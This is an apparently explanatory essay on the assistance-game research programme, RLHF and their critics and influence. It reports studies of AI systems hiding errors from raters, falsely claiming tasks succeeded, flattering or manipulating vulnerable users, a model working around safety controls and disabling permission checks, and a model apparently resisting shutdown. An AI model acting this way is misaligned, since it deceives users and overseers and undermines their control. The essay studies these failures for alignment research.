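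Models trained with RLHF were also commercially successful. Ouyang and colleagues argued that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers had, it was more cost-effective to spend more on alignment than to build larger models. They thought developers might never adopt a safety method that made models less capable, and presented RLHF's small losses in capability as an advantage. By the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. People use ChatGPT for many reasons besides the way OpenAI trained it, and there was no rival product trained through an assistance game to compare it with. Commercial success can explain why developers kept improving RLHF, but not why they tried it in 2017, when they were training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

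The lack of a model of human behaviour and the difficulty of planning best explain why developers originally used RLHF rather than assistance games. Cheap data and pretrained models that already encoded broad knowledge then made RLHF good enough for commercial products, and any alternative had to beat a method that already worked. None of this shows that developers compared the two approaches and found assistance games worse.

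### Whether RLHF is already an assistance game

If RLHF is a crude assistance game, the programme's researchers could claim that developers adopted their idea after all. Christiano and colleagues gave this reading some support in 2017, when they wrote that their method could be seen as a specific instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. Carroll's survey described the same method as a game in which the machine asks about the most informative pair of clips at each turn and updates its belief from the answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also treats RLHF as a special case of assistance.

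The formal claim is right, but Carroll fitted every method in his survey into the same framework, including debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and plain imitation of people. If all of these count as assistance games, nearly any method a developer chose would count too. Carroll valued the framework as a way to compare the methods, which is a more modest use than as a guide to training.

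RLHF is a special case of the assistance game in which the human communicates only through comparisons, and that communication is assumed to end once the reward model is fixed. It therefore corresponds to the case where, as Russell concedes, uncertainty makes no difference and the game reduces to the standard model. The off-switch theorem gives no reason to expect deference in that case, because a user's objection can't change the score that the model was trained to maximise. A model trained with RLHF may still ask questions or accept shutdown, but it does so because raters or written principles favoured that behaviour.

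RLHF did not obviously descend from the assistance game either. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the basic approach of work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking people for feedback closely followed another 2012 paper. All three papers predate the assistance game. Christiano and colleagues presented the connection to Berkeley's framework as another way to look at their work.

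### Pleasing a rater who sees only part of the picture

Supporters of assistance games argued that a system trained to win approval would learn to win it by the wrong means. Lang and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, proved one version of this for a rater who can't see everything the system did and scores it by what probably happened. In that case, RLHF rewards the system for how good its behaviour looks, which can differ from how good it is.

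In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because a hidden failure is harder to repair. Installing openly is then worth 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.

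A log with no message could mean that the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the rater considers these equally likely, the silent log looks worth −3, and hiding errors appears to be worth

½ · 6 + ½ · (−3) = 1.5

This is more than the 1 for installing openly, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors. It would teach openness only if a rater who saw a silent log thought a hidden failure was more than two thirds likely.

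Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". The opposite fault, "overjustification", is spending too much effort on looking good. For example, an assistant might print a long log that the user doesn't want, so that nobody suspects it of skipping a step. They proved that when RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the optimal one. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

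Lang and colleagues also tried a remedy in the spirit of the assistance game, giving the learning algorithm a correct model of what the rater sees and believes. In four small tests, ordinary RLHF never chose the best action and the corrected version chose it three times, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In some cases the rater's choices don't contain enough information to determine which action is best, however well the algorithm models the rater. And in practice nobody knows exactly what a rater believes.

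There is some evidence that real systems respond to the incentive the theorem describes. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led language models to mislead human evaluators into giving wrong feedback on factual and coding questions.

### Users as targets

Williams and colleagues, including Dragan, studied what happens when the users themselves are the raters. This approach tempts developers because they don't have to pay for a thumbs-up. The researchers took a Llama model that had already had safety training and trained it over several rounds on the approval of simulated users.

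In one scenario, a user wants to book a trip but can't see that the booking tool has failed. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users tempted by drugs, violence or theft rewarded the model for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second scenario reward encouragement, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else sound advice. To do this, it had to infer something about the person from the conversation, which an assistance game also requires, but here the inference served to gain approval.

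The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the first model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

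No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues admit that the scenario in which users take advice on risky behaviour was unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small share of real users reward harmful replies, which seems plausible. How much harm a company would cause by training on its users' approval depends on how many such users there are and what other rewards it uses.

In April 2025 OpenAI did something close to this experiment when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI concluded that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that these ratings had probably made the problem worse.

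OpenAI's checks before launch had missed the model's flattery. The model did well on automated tests, and a trial group of users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It changed the model's instructions two days after the rollout finished and began restoring the previous version the next day.

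The episode supports the prediction that systems trained on approval will optimise for approval, since OpenAI linked the fault to the reward. It doesn't show that an assistance game would have avoided the fault. An assistant that treats a thumbs-up as evidence of what the user wants would make the same mistake if its model of people didn't account for how often they approve of flattery. The language model also did nothing to prevent its own withdrawal. People noticed the fault and OpenAI controlled which version was in use, so OpenAI could correct it whether or not the model would have deferred.

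OpenAI responded by promising to measure flattery before each launch, to let behaviour problems block a release even when users like the model, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also said it would refine its training to steer models away from flattery. Anthropic responded to its own failures by teaching the model principles and the reasons for them, then auditing the trained model and monitoring it in use. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting a badly designed reward, and say that developers must still find ways to make rewards agree with the constitution.

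In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim it had finished tasks that it hadn't. But it was less honest under pressure than recent models, and more willing to state something it knew to be false when told to, if it judged the harm to be low. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored inside the company, the model worked around a safety control or launched helper programs with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found that it did so to finish the user's task, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised.

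## What researchers who worked on the programme, and its critics, now say

Someone who calls assistance games a failure may mean that the theory is wrong, that it is right but doesn't apply to the AI systems people build, or that nobody has properly tried it. These claims need different evidence, but people who look back on the programme in public often don't distinguish between them. Most of these people studied at CHAI or argued with those who did. They can explain how the research went and why they stopped doing it. Their accounts of why companies chose other methods are less reliable, because the students among them were at Berkeley while OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF.

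### A former student's post-mortem

Lawrence Chan came to CHAI as an intern in 2017, when Hadfield-Menell suggested the project that became *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. He later returned as a doctoral student, with Russell as one of his advisers, and then moved to METR, which evaluates AI systems. In 2026 he published a post-mortem of the paper, seven years after its release.

Chan wrote the first formal definition in less than a week, but solving the game took much longer, because the POMDP software of the time was very poor at handling an assistant that has to track the human's changing beliefs. Chan instead trained a neural network with a memory, which learned what to keep track of. On some of the problems, he ran an exact solver for hours to confirm that the network had found the best policy.

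A leading machine learning conference rejected the paper in 2018. Its reviewers asked what the practical lessons were and pointed out that most of the experiments used slot machines even though the framework was general. Chan and colleagues then dropped everything except the slot machines and added theorems. Chan now thinks this cut removed most of what had made the idea interesting. He still most values the proof that an assistant can do badly forever if it ignores that a person is learning, but he would rather have one simple test with real people than the other theorems.

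Chan thinks assistance games in general were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and weren't very fruitful as theory either. He considers RLHF, the default by 2022, much cruder than what the Berkeley papers had proposed. He says that nobody in AI safety has really built on his own paper, that its main effect was on his career, and that researchers have largely abandoned formal theories of reward learning "for a reason".

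Chan has no obvious motive to disparage his own work, and he saw first-hand how hard these games are to solve. His account of that difficulty also agrees with the complexity results and with the tiny size of the kitchens that exact methods could handle in 2018. His statement that the field has emptied is less well supported. He names one exception himself, Joar Skalse, whose theorems on misspecified human models are part of a larger attempt, set out in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, to give reward learning a theoretical foundation. Two more papers with new theorems about assistance games appeared in July 2026, so a small group is still at work. On whether the theory is fruitful, Skalse's results partly support Chan, because many of them show how inference goes wrong and few make an assistant easier to build.

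Chan had held similar views while he was at CHAI. Replying to Scott Alexander's essay in 2022, he estimated that fewer than half of CHAI's researchers focused on the risks of very advanced AI, and that perhaps a quarter of those worked on assistance games. He wasn't working on them himself at the time. He wrote that nobody had a good way to compute explicit probabilities over complicated reward functions for the tasks that leading AI systems perform. He also broadly accepted Yudkowsky's objection about deference, and thought the approach left little margin for error in the prior or the human model.

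Another CHAI student had informally surveyed colleagues about the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky, and two thirds sided more with Yudkowsky. Few people knew the theory better than they did, but Chan didn't say how many had answered, and he warned that Russell's real views were more nuanced than the published exchange suggested.

### Promising for a different kind of AI

Richard Ngo, who had written a curriculum on AI alignment, thought Russell's proposal almost entirely failed to address the core problems. The assistant needs a rule for updating its beliefs about what people want, and the rule has to lead it to a good goal. Ngo argued that writing such a rule restates the old problem of specifying a good goal, and that the assistant's uncertainty is a distraction. He said that many alignment researchers shared his low opinion of the proposal, partly because Russell was far more sceptical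 of deep learning than they were.

Ngo is right that the approach depends mostly on the rule the machine uses to update its beliefs about human goals. Armstrong and Mindermann made the same point more rigorously by proving that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals. But this doesn't show that specifying the rule is as hard as writing down human values. Chan, whose views were otherwise close to the critics', agreed with Russell and Yudkowsky that it is easier to have a machine learn human values than to write them down.

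Ngo's remarks prompted an online discussion of whether CIRL was a promising agenda. Rohin Shah, who had published on assistance games at CHAI before moving to Google DeepMind, gave a more favourable answer. He thought the approach was promising if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search, but not if it came from scaled-up deep learning. He also thought most of the usual reasons for doubting it were bad.

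His distinction depends on where the intelligence comes from. In a planning program, engineers write the parts that represent beliefs and choose actions, so they can build in uncertainty about the reward. Deep learning instead searches an enormous number of possible programs for one that performs well in training. The intelligence is in the program it finds, and nobody designs how that program works.

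Suppose a model learns to ask before it deletes a file. It may ask because it is unsure what the user wants and expects the answer to help, or because asking before deletions scored well in training. The two versions behave identically on every training example, but only the first has a general reason to ask before an unfamiliar action, such as cancelling a payment. An assistance game describes the first version but does not provide a way to ensure that training produces it. Shah added that anyone who tries to solve this problem ends up rediscovering much of the rest of alignment research.

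AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant of 2025, shows that designers can combine planning with deep learning, at least where they can list the possible goals block by block. One output of its deep networks is an explicit belief about the goal, which a search procedure uses during training. The experiment doesn't remove Shah's worry, because it tested the assistant only on the kind of task it was trained for.

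In another exchange, Shah compared assistance games to the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's fuel to the speed it can reach. He said that someone who wanted to go to the Moon should have been excited to discover the equation, even with 99% of the work still ahead. A critic answered that the rocket equation accounted for well over 5% of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, whereas assistance games accounted for less than 5%, and probably less than 1%, of the conceptual work of alignment. Shah thought there was about a 50% chance that one standing objection would eventually doom the approach, but said that if this were the only objection, researchers should obviously pursue the approach. Nobody could measure these percentages, but they show that Shah supported assistance games as a gamble with good odds, not as a method he expected to work.

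### A claim about what everyone thinks

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote that Russell's programme was "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning". Belrose was arguing against pausing AI development, and said that alignment research had gone badly before 2020, when researchers had no capable general models to study, and that a pause would bring those conditions back. As evidence, Belrose linked to a review by Shah and to comments by Alex Turner, another alignment researcher.

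Daniel Filan, who had been a doctoral student at CHAI, followed the links and replied that they didn't support the claim that CIRL was irrelevant to deep learning. One led to a review, Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of *Human Compatible*. Shah wrote that Russell's proposal would require a change in the whole way people do AI, but Filan thought that didn't make it irrelevant to deep learning. In 2016, building helpful chatbots out of language models would also have required such a change, yet research on language models was clearly relevant to deep learning. The review even described a paper that applied deep reinforcement learning to a similar game. The other link led to a page of Turner's, where Filan found a comment critical of CIRL but no such claim.

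Shah then replied that Belrose had misrepresented him. He said that assistance games address what an AI system should do, while deep learning addresses how to make it do that, so researchers can use deep learning to solve assistance games, as he and his co-authors had done in one paper. He thought chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude had turned out much like assistants, which he counted as a successful prediction, though he doubted that CHAI's work on CIRL had done much to cause it. He now considered it more urgent to work out how to make AI systems do what they should, and was happy to be described as mildly against further work on assistance games.

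When asked, Turner also supported Belrose. He thought, "with moderate confidence", that assistance games were mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, but he gave no reasons. The person who had asked him disagreed and said that deep learning could handle this kind of work as well as it could handle anything.

Belrose may still have been right about the general mood. Ngo and the person he was talking to had both reported widespread pessimism, though the latter said this might reflect the sort of people he knew. But Ngo's central objection would apply to any kind of AI, and the survey at CHAI was about Yudkowsky's argument over deference, so neither is evidence of a consensus about deep learning in particular.

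### A way to analyse problems, or a solution to them

Hadfield-Menell has defended the papers, saying critics mistook their purpose. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described an assistance game as primarily an analytical tool, which researchers can use to state assumptions about a person, a machine and a goal, and then work out how well a given pair of strategies would do. He called the 2016 game the simplest base case, and said real life would involve many people, changing rewards and much hidden information.

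He described ordinary supervised learning as a language for stating goals, in which people explain what they want by labelling examples. The theory lets researchers compare such languages and study how bad the results are when a person makes a mistake in one. People's limited ability to express themselves then becomes part of the problem, because no machine can rely on perfect instructions.

Hadfield-Menell also said that building current systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought methods for tracking uncertainty weren't good enough to work in a system powerful enough to be dangerous. In his view, the theory's value for long-term safety was in showing which research was worth doing, above all research on measuring uncertainty about what people want. He was more hopeful about nearer-term products. He thought a company such as Facebook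 might be able to give its recommender system richer goals than clicks, and that developers would plan from the start for people to keep correcting their systems.

Some of CHAI's later work is the kind of analysis he had in mind. Lang and colleagues used the framework to work out when RLHF rewards a system for hiding its errors, without proposing to replace RLHF with an assistance game. The framework can be useful for such analysis even if no developer ever builds the optimal assistant.

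About ten years after the first paper, Hadfield-Menell discussed the subject in a long public argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the criticism had appeared. Hadfield-Menell said that for a decade people had sought him out at conferences, and even in his laboratory, to persuade him that CIRL didn't solve alignment, though he had never believed that it did. He identified the strongest claim in *The Off-Switch Game* as its conclusion that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives "leads to safer designs". That claim falls well short of a solution, but it is still advice about how to build machines and not only a way of analysing them.

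Habryka replied that critics were responding to Russell, who was far better known and had presented the idea as a new basis for AI. He thought the 2016 paper was measured but didn't explain what it was for. He also rejected the complaint that critics had dismissed the work. By his count, the forum had carried more than a hundred posts on CIRL, and at least five researchers had worked on it full-time for years. He said many of them later felt they could have used the time better. Habryka had read the paper more than five times, but his account of how those researchers felt is second-hand.

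Chan, who also took part, gave each of them some support. Hadfield-Menell had explained the analytical reading to him in person from about 2017, and Chan thought most of CHAI's early papers fitted it. But Chan said many people at CHAI hadn't understood it and reviewers kept looking for an algorithm. Shah had set out a similar reading in several places, and Hadfield-Menell had made the point in an earlier interview, but Chan had never written it up, and as far as he knew the forum had hardly discussed it. He regretted that nobody had used the game to analyse other researchers' safety proposals, which he guessed would have taken about 25 hours and improved the whole debate.

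Hadfield-Menell draws the lesson that anyone who proposes a solution to alignment should be able to explain how it maintains appropriate uncertainty about the goal. Habryka doubts that people can measure this uncertainty in modern AI systems. His doubt is reasonable for most language models, which have no separate output that estimates what a user wants. The Minecraft assistant does have one, so designers can apply Hadfield-Menell's test if they build a system with it in mind.

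### Which verdict the testimony supports

None of these researchers or critics claims to have found an error in the main theorems. Carey, whose counterexamples are the most damaging, accepted the earlier proofs but changed their assumptions. Hadfield-Menell dismisses Carey's paper because of that change, but the counterexamples matter if the new assumptions are more realistic. The critics reject the larger claim that uncertainty about the reward would keep a powerful machine open to correction. Russell defended a version of that claim, while Hadfield-Menell says he himself never made it.

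The view that the theory is sound but doesn't fit current systems has the most support, including from people with reason to favour the theory. Shah, Chan and Hadfield-Menell all said something close to this. However, Shah and Hadfield-Menell were speaking before 2025, and at that time nobody had solved a sizeable assistance game. Their point about what goes on inside a trained network still stands, but the Minecraft experiment has weakened the argument that such games are too hard to solve.

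The third verdict comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who in 2025 offered their Minecraft assistant as evidence that researchers had been too quick to dismiss assistance games in complex settings. They had an interest in saying so, and Russell and Dragan were among them. Their claim can be reconciled with Habryka's count of researchers and posts, because the two accounts concern different kinds of effort. People spent years developing and debating the theory, but far fewer tried to build a large assistant. No leading developer is known to have used assistance games to train a language model at the scale of its commercial products.

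These accounts come from about ten people, many of whom have worked together, taught one another or argued for years. They volunteered their views, mostly in online comments, and both those who left the subject and those who stayed have reason to defend their choice. None of them describes attending a company meeting where engineers considered an assistance game for a product and rejected it.

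## Influence through people, concepts and teaching

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have hired several of the people who developed assistance games, but neither company is known to use them to train its language models. Any influence the programme has had on these companies has so far probably come through people and ideas rather than its algorithms. Russell can also reach students through the AI textbook he co-wrote, which is one of the most widely used.

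### Where the researchers went

CHAI's undated directory, *Our People*, lists what many former members do now, but some entries are out of date. It still lists Micah Carroll as a doctoral student, while MATS's page *Micah Carroll* lists him as a member of OpenAI's safety team, on leave from Berkeley. More recent pages also give the positions of Dragan (FAR AI's page *Anca Dragan*), Shah (an 80,000 Hours interview) and Adam Gleave (a Foresight Institute profile).

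| Researcher | Work on assistance games | Latest listed post |
|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Original definition | Director of AI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind; professor at Berkeley |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Original definition | Professor at MIT |
| Rohin Shah | Comparison with reward learning | Head of alignment and safety for artificial general intelligence, Google DeepMind |
| Jaime Fisac | Humans who teach | Professor at Princeton |
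| Smitha Milli | When to obey orders | Research scientist, Meta |
| Lawrence Chan | Humans who are still learning | METR |
| Adam Gleave | Fragility of deference | Head of FAR AI, a non-profit for alignment research |
| Micah Carroll | *Overcooked*; changing preferences | Safety team, OpenAI |
| Cassidy Laidlaw | Minecraft assistant | Doctoral student at Berkeley |

These posts show that the programme trained people whom others wanted to hire. Judging by their recent work, some still use its ideas and some do not.

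Laidlaw uses assistance games most directly. *AssistanceZero* presents them as an alternative to RLHF, and the directory lists "scalable methods for solving assistance games" among his main interests. Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT also still works on them, but they are only a small part of its research. Of the eight papers the group lists for 2025, one is about assistance games. The others cover subjects such as deepfakes, the risks of open-weight models, and whether tests of a model's cultural values are reliable.

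Shah's team has moved furthest from the original ideas. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe nearly two years of research without mentioning assistance games. One of the team's main interests is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When a task is too hard for the model to do without these written steps, they should contain real information about what it is doing, and another model or a person can read them for signs of sabotage or deception. The steps can misrepresent how the model reached its answer on easy tasks, where it may not need them.

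This kind of safety depends on people being able to watch the machine, whereas in the off-switch game safety comes from the machine's uncertainty about what people want. To prepare for models whose reasoning nobody can read, the team is also working on limiting what such models could do and on examining their internal workings. Shah and Dragan co-wrote an essay for the DeepMind Institute in favour of keeping models' reasoning readable.

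At Berkeley, Carroll studied machines that change people's preferences, then language models that learn to manipulate the users who rate them. MATS lists his present interests as deception by AI, ways to supervise systems that are hard to check, and whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. He still studies what a machine might do to win a person's approval, but his later experiments don't require solving an assistance game. Milli made a similar shift. According to CHAI, Milli has measured the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm and designs objectives for systems that interact with people. This work still addresses how to choose a good objective, but it doesn't use the solution assistance games proposed, an assistant that is uncertain about the objective.

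The programme now has a second generation of researchers too. Stephen Casper worked with CHAI and then took a doctorate under Hadfield-Menell, according to the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*. He is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, and the Berkman Klein Center describes his subjects as safeguards, incidents and governance. He was the first author of a 2023 survey of the problems and limits of RLHF, and at least eleven of the survey's 32 authors appear in CHAI's directory. CHAI had spent years studying how machines misinterpret people, so it was well placed to criticise RLHF, the method companies had chosen, whether or not it still favoured its own.

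### Uncertainty about the goal

Among the programme's concepts, the idea that a machine should be uncertain about its objective has the most clearly documented influence. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) starts from two known faults in agents built on language models. In long conversations, such agents often decide too early what the user wants and fail to recover, and their picture of a partner's plans is unstable. Ma, Qu and colleagues attribute both faults to poor tracking of uncertainty and credit assistance games with analysing this kind of failure.

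It also says that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents, nine years after the games were first defined. Ma and colleagues attribute this to two assumptions: that a person's preferences stay fixed, and that they come from a set specified in advance. Someone planning a cake may begin by asking for "cake ingredients", then settle on a vanilla cake for twelve, and say only when asked that it must be dairy-free. A favourite brand of flour may come up even later.

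Their "open-universe assistance game" therefore replaces the single hidden θ with a set of goals that can change at every step t:

θ → {θₜ¹, θₜ², θₜ³, …}

The reward is the number of current goals that the agent has satisfied. This is simple, but it gives "no dairy" the same weight as the brand of flour, even if a guest has an allergy.

Ma and colleagues don't try to solve this game exactly. In their method, called GOOD, a language model proposes several sets of goals that would fit the conversation, revises them after each exchange and discards the unlikely ones. In one version it then compares the remaining sets in pairs. The likelier set gets two points in its favour and the other gets two against. If both seem equally likely, each gets a point in its favour, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a point against. A set with α points for it and β against has the score

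α / (α + β)

A set that wins two comparisons and loses one has α = 4 and β = 2, for a score of about 0.67. The method also calculates how uncertain this score is:

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² · (α + β + 1))

Here the variance is about 0.032. If the set had been in twice as many comparisons and won the same proportion, its score would be the same and the variance would fall to about 0.017. The agent acts on sets whose score is high enough and whose variance is low enough, and it may ask the user about the others.

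The score resembles a probability, but two sets that tie for first both get the top score, even if only one of them can be right. An assistant with a proper belief would divide its confidence between them, which would give it a reason to ask. GOOD can rank guesses about what a user wants, but the theorems about deference require an assistant that can estimate how likely each guess is to be wrong.

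Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. It matched users' wishes better than agents without an explicit list of goals. The users were simulated, and a language model judged most of the results, with some checks by people. The goals are ordinary sentences, so anyone can read the list, which is an advantage over older ways of representing uncertainty.

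Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the paper, so it shows that the programme can still produce new methods but not that outsiders have adopted its idea. The idea also had earlier sources. In 2007, Fern and colleagues described an assistant that kept probabilities over a user's goals, and in 2015 Soares and colleagues discussed uncertainty as a route to corrigibility, though they doubted it would be enough.

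### Two parties, and a reward that is only evidence

The view of alignment as an interaction between two parties is harder to attribute to Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem* (announced in CHAI, 2021), takes the term "principal-agent" from economics, where researchers had long studied how a principal, such as an employer, can get an agent with different knowledge or interests to do what the principal wants. Ma and colleagues also draw on cognitive science, including models of how listeners work out a speaker's meaning from an incomplete remark and evidence that people partly form their preferences while talking about them. The assistance game's own contribution was to give both players the same reward, give one of them private knowledge of it, and let both plan around that difference in knowledge.

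The programme's most widely used product is the *Overcooked* benchmark. Carroll says he is probably best known for developing it and for his work on human-AI collaboration. Many other research groups have since used the benchmark, and its influence is easy to trace because they test their agents in the same simulated kitchens. But the standard game has no hidden reward, so these researchers study how to coordinate with a person rather than how to find out what the person wants.

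The third concept, treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer meant, spread mainly through people at CHAI. Beth Barnes, an intern in the first cohort in 2017, implemented methods for inverse reward design and proved some of their properties. Steven Wang worked with Hadfield-Menell on extensions, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov studied how to combine several faulty, conflicting reward functions.

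This idea also has earlier precedents. Before becoming a CHAI investigator, Satinder Singh worked with colleagues on the difference between the reward a designer gives a machine and the outcome the designer wants. Inverse reward design built on their account. Lawyers face a similar problem when a contract doesn't cover what happened and they have to ask what the parties intended. A later system that looks beyond the literal wording of its instructions could have been influenced by any of these traditions.

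### The textbook and the internships

Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* offered the programme its largest audience. CHAI says that more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the book and that it has been translated into 13 languages. Earlier editions took the machine's objective as given, but the fourth edition, published in 2020, drops that assumption. It covers the off-switch game in its chapter on simple decisions and assistance games in the one on decisions with several agents.

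Coverage in a standard textbook puts the framework beside search, logic and probability, which few ideas in AI safety have achieved. The coverage doesn't show how many students learn the framework, because the figure of 1,300 universities includes every university that uses the book, and a lecturer can teach a full course on search and machine learning without reaching either passage. Students who do reach the off-switch game learn it as an example in decision theory, which may not change how they later build systems.

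CHAI's internships reached far fewer people but left clearer results. According to CHAI (2020), an intern works on a research project with a mentor, attends weekly seminars and takes part in the annual workshop. A later listing, *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, gives a usual length of 12 to 16 weeks and pay of $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 for remote work. It says that most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. (AI generated the listing's text.)

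Several of the theorems and experiments on assistance games came out of these placements. Andrew Garber's project was to extend the theory to cases where the human and the assistant see different things, and he became first author of the paper on the partially observable off-switch game. Leon Lang's project was to add partial observability and limited computing power to the theory, and he later led the work on how RLHF can reward a system for hiding its errors. Lukas Berglund joined Laidlaw to build a benchmark for assistance games with unknown goals, and is a co-author of the Minecraft paper.

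Many other interns worked on unrelated subjects, such as attacks on models that process images, inference in Bayesian networks, and a tool for tracking AI policy. In 2024 the centre also offered a policy internship for students who wanted to turn policy goals into technical requirements. CHAI (2024) still described its mission in the notice for that internship as reorienting AI research "towards provably beneficial systems", but the internships covered a much wider range of subjects than that phrase suggests.

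### What the money was for

Four grants recommended by one funder come to about $18.4 million:

| Grant | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016, five years | $5,555,550 | Launch the centre |
| November 2019, two years | $200,000 | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| January 2021, five years | $11,955,246 | Expand research and student training |
| To a partner organisation, two years | $705,000 | Support for CHAI and machine learning researchers |

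The first figure comes from Open Philanthropy (2016), and the next two come from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. In the last case, Open Philanthropy gave the money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that works with the centre and hired researchers for it. The total excludes at least two earlier grants to the same charity.

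In 2016 the funder expected the centre to study inverse reinforcement learning from sources such as text and video, the structure of human values, and goals that depend on vague terms such as "health". It did not make the grant conditional on solving any particular game. It wanted to build up the field, and it thought Russell paid more attention to the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of comparable standing.

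The renewal raised average funding from about $1.1 million a year to $2.4 million. This suggests the funder was satisfied, although the renewal notice doesn't mention any result that persuaded it. Russell had estimated that a fully funded centre could eventually spend about $7 million a year, so the larger grant would have covered about a third of that.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Without Open Philanthropy's grant, the centre probably would not have launched in 2016. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce such a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide that soon. His existing grants included $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had already committed most of this money or soon would.

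The assistance game, the idea with which the centre began, predates the centre itself. Hadfield-Menell had been a doctoral student at Berkeley since 2013, and the paper that defined the game appeared in June 2016, two months before the centre opened. The grant that made the centre possible can be credited in part with the later work of its students and interns, but not with the game.

CHAI's effect on careers is harder to judge because people who joined may already have been interested in its work. Shah began his doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. He might well have entered the field without CHAI. It may still have made him better at the work or made his later appointment possible, but his present job alone can't show how much CHAI contributed.

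Other people had several influences. Gleave took his doctorate under Russell, but he also studied at Cambridge, worked at DeepMind with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, and held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Any of these could have contributed to his decision to found FAR AI. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety research in many places, so without CHAI, some of the same money might have trained some of the same people elsewhere.

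Two ideas can be similar without one having influenced the other. Shah and Farquhar report that their team investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. This resembles a lesson from the off-switch game, in which a machine can resist shutdown without any survival instinct. The head of the team had published on assistance games, which makes it easy to assume a connection.

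But the summary credits the finding to "model forensics", the detailed investigation of suspicious behaviour, and does not link it to assistance games. An investigator who had never heard of assistance games could have read the instructions, noticed the ambiguity and tested a clearer version. Shah's training may have helped someone think of that explanation sooner, but we would need an account from the investigators to establish this.

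Ma and colleagues' paper is different because it cites the 2016 definition, writes out its parts and identifies the one it changes, replacing a fixed θ with a set of goals. This shows where the authors got their framework, but not that the agent depended on it. They also drew on cognitive scientists who model how people infer one another's goals, and a group that began from that research might have built a very similar agent.

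## How proponents have restated the programme since 2019

In *Human Compatible*, Russell described a theorem he hoped researchers would one day prove. Its premises would describe a machine's components, how they connect and what each learns from. Its conclusion would be that the machine is very likely to do almost as much good for people as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. The conclusion would have to hold however intelligent the components became. He added that researchers were a long way from proving this for a really intelligent machine in the real world.

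In 2019, "provably beneficial" described a goal, since the existing proofs, such as that of the off-switch theorem, concerned small games. Russell has kept the goal, but he now also makes demands about how engineers build machines, what those machines may do and who has to approve them.

### What the 2019 proposal took for granted

Any such theorem has to assume that the machine solves the assistance game at least approximately, that its prior includes something close to what people want, and that its human model correctly links what people do to what they want. Russell accepted in the book that people's irrationality and changing preferences make the last assumption hard to satisfy. He left open how a machine should weigh the interests of many people and treat envy and spite. He also accepted that the proposal would not stop a criminal from building a machine of the old kind, or stop people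 from becoming too dependent on machines that work well.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) introduced the book as proposing a "novel solution", which is stronger than these caveats allow. Russell has usually made the claim conditional. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he says that if machines solve the game, one would hope people will be happy with the result. He thinks researchers can prove this "under certain assumptions".

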